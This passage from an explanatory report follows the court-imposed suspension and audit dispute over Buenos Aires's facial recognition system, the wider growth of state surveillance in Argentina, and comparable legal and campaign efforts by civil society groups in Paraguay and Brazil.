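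Only CELS won anything further on appeal. The court found CELS's claim of discrimination unproven, but noted that some technical information about the software had not emerged in the case. Liberatori had required working oversight bodies, and the court therefore added that, before any restart, those bodies must investigate and test the software, with the city's help, to find out whether it affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. The court set no maximum difference in error rates and did not say who would decide whether the results were acceptable.

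The court also required the city to inform the public before restarting the system. The city must publicise the system and explain how it works and its rules to residents and organisations that ask, through the public security forums in each district. These residents and organisations can submit observations, which the ministry must answer, but the ministry has to change the system only if it considers this appropriate.

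## After the rulings, in Buenos Aires and across Latin America

### Where the system stands

The latest account of the SRFP's status is Abel's *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026), published on the Argentine news site AgendAR on 6 October. It reported that the suspension had ended on condition that the system could undergo an audit, and that the parties were still discussing what kind of audit. In August, Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026), the Spanish edition of *Sensing the Surveillance State*, had described the SRFP as suspended.

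Abel names no court and gives no date for the decision. It may have been a new ruling issued shortly before the article, since Abel mentions a ban on the supplier using data from the city's cameras to train its own AI, which was not among the main orders of 2022 and 2023. The rest closely resembles the appeal ruling of April 2023, which already allowed a restart once the oversight bodies were working and had tested the software. Either way, the city still needed an audit in early October, and neither account reports that the cameras were being used to search for fugitives again.

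By then, the parties had been arguing about the audit for more than two and a half years. The court called a hearing in February 2024 to settle the conditions for restarting the system, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court*. The parties could not agree, so the court kept the suspension in place. It told the city, ODIA, CELS and Fundación Vía Libre to draw up an institutional framework, a budget and a method for the audit, but set no date for a restart, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

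One proposal was a "black box" audit, in which testers feed faces into the system and check the results without seeing how the software reaches them. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, accepted that this was a market standard but thought it inadequate for a critical technology used by the state. The security ministry also offered to switch the SRFP on and audit it while it ran. Beatriz Busaniche, president of Vía Libre, who attended the hearing, said the offer failed because nobody may use the system until the legal controls are in place. "The big problem is who does the audit and how," she said.

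The ministry's offer had some practical merit, because a live trial would measure errors on moving, badly lit faces, which the city's tests on its own staff could not do reliably. But it would expose passers-by to the mistaken stops that an audit should prevent. Having volunteers walk past the cameras could provide some of the same information without officers stopping strangers.

Abel describes two more thorough options, in which auditors would either examine the system's data for effects on privacy or separate the software into its modules and test each one. Each type of audit would find different faults. A black box test with enough faces could show whether the software makes more mistakes with women or people with darker skin, which the appeal court wanted to know. It could not have shown that the search list included people without warrants, which experts discovered in 2022 only because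 they had the databases and logs.

Testing the modules would also need the manufacturer's help. About a year before Abel's article, the contractor said it could not supply any information because it held only a commercial licence for another company's system.

The city now wants a more transparent supplier, according to Abel, and has reportedly already hired Clearview AI, a US company whose search engine uses photographs collected from the internet. Judges would have to request each addition to the search list, instead of the list being copied automatically from CONARC every day. This would make it harder to search for people without a court order, and a judge dealing with one case would be more likely to notice a wrong identity number. But the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past, which is ADC's main reason for demanding a ban.

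### The city's case for the technology

City officials have defended the SRFP mainly by citing the number of people it caught. El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei* reports that after the suspension in April 2022, the deputy head of the city government, Emmanuel Ferrario, wrote on Twitter that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. That is roughly the city's total for everyone the SRFP had caught, and the search list included minor offences, so it is very unlikely that all of them were murderers or rapists.

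Biometric Update gives a lower total of over 1,700 fugitives, including people accused of homicide, robbery and sexual crimes. That is still a substantial number for a system that ran for just under a year. Neither total shows how many of them the police would have found without the system.

More recently, the city has made a broader case for its cameras and policing. In Infobae's *Horacio Giménez, ministro de Seguridad porteño* (2026), the security minister put the city's homicide rate at 2.5 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 3.7 nationally. He attributed the fall in the main crimes to new patrol vehicles, more than 4,000 experienced recruits, 1,000 newly graduated cadets, a reorganised ministry and more night patrols. The article also lists video surveillance among the foundations of the city's policy in 2025.

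The SRFP had been out of regular use since 2020, so the city achieved this homicide rate without it. That weakens any argument that the city needs live facial recognition to be safe, although the technology might still help find more fugitives.

### Systems outside the city's control

The rulings applied to the city's authorities, and other Argentine governments kept adopting the technology. Juan Brodersen (2025), in Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial*, reported that Argentina had six active initiatives, up from four in 2021. These included systems in the province of Salta and the municipality of Tigre, as well as SIBIOS, the federal biometric identification system. New projects were advancing in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes.

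The rise from four to six is a weak measure of growth. The six initiatives include a federal and a municipal system, so they cannot cover the six provinces that ADC's Alejandro Segarra counted in 2022. The two counts must be based on different definitions. Salta and Tigre were also using or testing the technology before the rulings.

Mar del Plata, a coastal city in the province of Buenos Aires, is a clearer case of a government that went ahead after the suspension. When Judge Gallardo suspended the SRFP in April 2022, the city's mayor, Guillermo Montenegro, was promoting the same kind of system, and the city council's security committee had approved it, according to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*. In July 2023, the city announced that it would use live facial recognition in public and wanted access to the fugitive database, according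 to Biometric Update.

The national government has also expanded its powers. Javier Milei, then a member of Congress, shared extracts from the 2022 suspension ruling and posts about it, which prompted Ferrario to defend the system. A year later, the election manifesto of Milei's alliance, La Libertad Avanza, proposed a national database of wanted people linked to facial recognition cameras. The proposal was much like the SRFP, but on a national scale.

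Amnesty International examined Milei's first two years in office, from December 2023 to December 2025. The government made most of its changes to security and intelligence by decree or ministerial resolution, without debate in Congress:

- An "anti-picket" protocol allows federal forces to break up protests without a warrant and to collect information on demonstrators, organisations and vehicles.
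- A new Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security has responsibilities that include facial recognition, digital monitoring and crime prediction, with no oversight body of its own.
- A reform of the federal police made monitoring social media without a court order an official function.
- A separate protocol governs facial recognition on images that the authorities already hold.

The protocol on stored images shows that the case against the SRFP does little to constrain the federal forces. The case stopped only a live search of the city's cameras, and federal investigators who analyse recordings afterwards use a different system under different rules. Amnesty International warns that many of the companies, technologies and facilities behind the SRFP are still active and could support cooperation between the two governments, but its report gives no example of such cooperation in its account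 of the SRFP.

The national security ministry spent at least US$1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025. It bought drones with thermal cameras and automatic tracking, a licence for Clearview AI, and another for Maltego, a program that gathers and links information from social media and other open sources. Amnesty International's figure comes from public procurement records, which exclude secret contracts, so the true total may be higher. Amnesty also sent three information requests to the ministry and one to the city, and received mostly partial answers. In reply to the first request, the ministry withheld some details about facial recognition, citing national security, and refused to answer any questions about its monitoring of social media.

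The city has expanded its network of fixed and mobile cameras, drones and devices in patrol cars, but does not publish their locations. In October 2025, Amnesty International and Argentine human rights groups used Google Street View to map the cameras within eight blocks of the National Congress, where many protests take place. Facial recognition software can run on existing cameras, so the map gives an idea of where people could be exposed to it, but does not show which cameras have the software.

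Amnesty International also interviewed 21 residents about how surveillance affected them. The interviewees included journalists, activists and four members of Amnesty's own youth group, and the research focused on people involved in protests near Congress. Some had become more selective about attending protests, and others censored themselves online or moved to safer messaging services. Their answers show how fear of identification can change behaviour, but not how common this is in the wider population.

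A bill published by the Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house of Congress, would set national rules for facial recognition. It covers national bodies that use the technology for public security, crime prevention or criminal investigation, and companies that develop it for them or sell it to them. It defines an algorithmic audit as an independent technical evaluation of how a system works, how accurate and biased it is, and whether it complies with the rules. That definition would settle part of the dispute in Buenos Aires, since it requires more than a test of accuracy. The provinces and the city would have to follow the law only if they chose to join it, so the systems in Salta and the capital could remain outside it.

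### ADC among other Latin American groups

ADC belongs to Al Sur, a consortium of eleven civil society and academic organisations from eight Latin American countries. TEDIC and Derechos Digitales are also members. In 2021 Al Sur published its first survey of government facial recognition projects in the region, for which ADC's Alejo Kiguel gathered data.

A different team updated the survey in late 2024 and early 2025. According to Clarín, the researchers rechecked the 38 initiatives from 2021 and added 45 new ones, for a total of 83 in 15 countries. They compared press reports, official documents and company data, and interviewed industry specialists. For each country, they filled in a standard form with each project's supplier, origin of technology, type of contract and status.

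The total more than doubled in four years, but the use of facial recognition may have grown less, because the 83 projects include some that may have ended since 2021 and the search was wider. The country results are more informative. Chile had the most active initiatives, followed by Brazil, which was also the region's main destination for Chinese surveillance technology. In Argentina, the team could confirm some details of contracts and operations only through investigative journalism, the same difficulty that ADC had in 2019.

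Groups in Paraguay and Brazil have used many of the same methods as ADC and ODIA, with different results.

| Effort | Method | Aim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADC, Buenos Aires | Information requests, campaign, declaratory action | Complete ban | First figures on mistaken stops; court refused to hear the suit |
| ODIA and CELS, Buenos Aires | Amparo | Strike down the SRFP's rules | Suspension and conditions for a restart |
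| TEDIC, Paraguay | Information requests and litigation | Disclosure about facial recognition cameras | Dispute before the inter-American human rights system |
| Idec, São Paulo | Civil suit against a metro operator | Stop the analysis of passengers' faces without consent | Idec won, with damages |
| Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, Brazil | Public campaign | Suspend facial recognition systems | Authorities still use the technology |

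Like ADC, TEDIC began by asking the authorities about their cameras. ADC received incomplete but useful answers within seven weeks and could then challenge the system itself. The Paraguayan authorities withheld the information on security grounds, and TEDIC spent years contesting the refusal before it turned to the inter-American system in June 2026. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right of access to information held by the state in *Claude Reyes v. Chile* (2006), so TEDIC has a firm principle to rely on. If TEDIC wins, other groups in the region could use the decision to demand contracts and error rates, though it would not in itself require any government to switch off its cameras.

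In 2018, the consumer organisation Idec sued ViaQuatro, the private operator of one of São Paulo's metro lines. ViaQuatro had installed screens with cameras that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotional reaction to advertisements. A court ruled against the company in 2021 and awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages, which an appeal court raised to 500,000 in 2023.

Idec had an advantage over ODIA because ViaQuatro was a business analysing its customers for commercial reasons without asking for their consent. The Buenos Aires appeal court relied on exceptions that let public authorities collect data without consent. Idec's victory therefore offers limited help against police systems, although both cases concerned people who could not use public transport without passing the cameras.

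The Brazilian campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights") is closer to "Con mi cara no" in name and method. According to Amnesty International, it calls for suspending facial recognition systems because the authorities use them abusively and with little transparency. Brazilian authorities have reported arrests through face matching at sports matches and other large events. Human rights groups there warn that the technology reproduces discrimination against Black and Indigenous people, while discrimination was less central to ADC's case against the SRFP.

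### Who treats Buenos Aires as a model

The city government was the first to offer the SRFP as an example to others. In 2019 its head, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, presented the system at an event with other Latin American municipal leaders, according to Abel. The city's supporters still make a similar argument about its security policy as a whole. Peirano (2026), in *Seguridad en la Ciudad de Buenos Aires*, called that policy a reference model for Latin America.

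Critics of facial recognition cite Buenos Aires for the opposite reason, usually referring to the court case. Xavier Ibarreche, who coordinated Al Sur's new survey, told Clarín that the suspension had set "a relevant precedent" in the controversy over such technologies. Amnesty International credits CELS and ODIA with the lawsuit and treats the SRFP as a warning about surveillance without effective controls. TEDIC's 2025 report has the same title as ADC's campaign, but it too cites Buenos Aires for a change of course that resulted from ODIA's case.

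Derechos Digitales cited ADC's findings and also submitted its own opinion, *Argentina amicus curiae en relacion con el expediente 182908 2020 0*, to the judges in ODIA's amparo. Other organisations, including Chatham House, have relied on ADC for facts about surveillance, while critics cite the ruling that ODIA and CELS won as their example.

Ibarreche's "precedent" is political rather than legal, because a decision by the city's courts does not bind judges in other provinces or countries. None of these organisations names a court that has followed the decision or a government that has dropped a system because of it.
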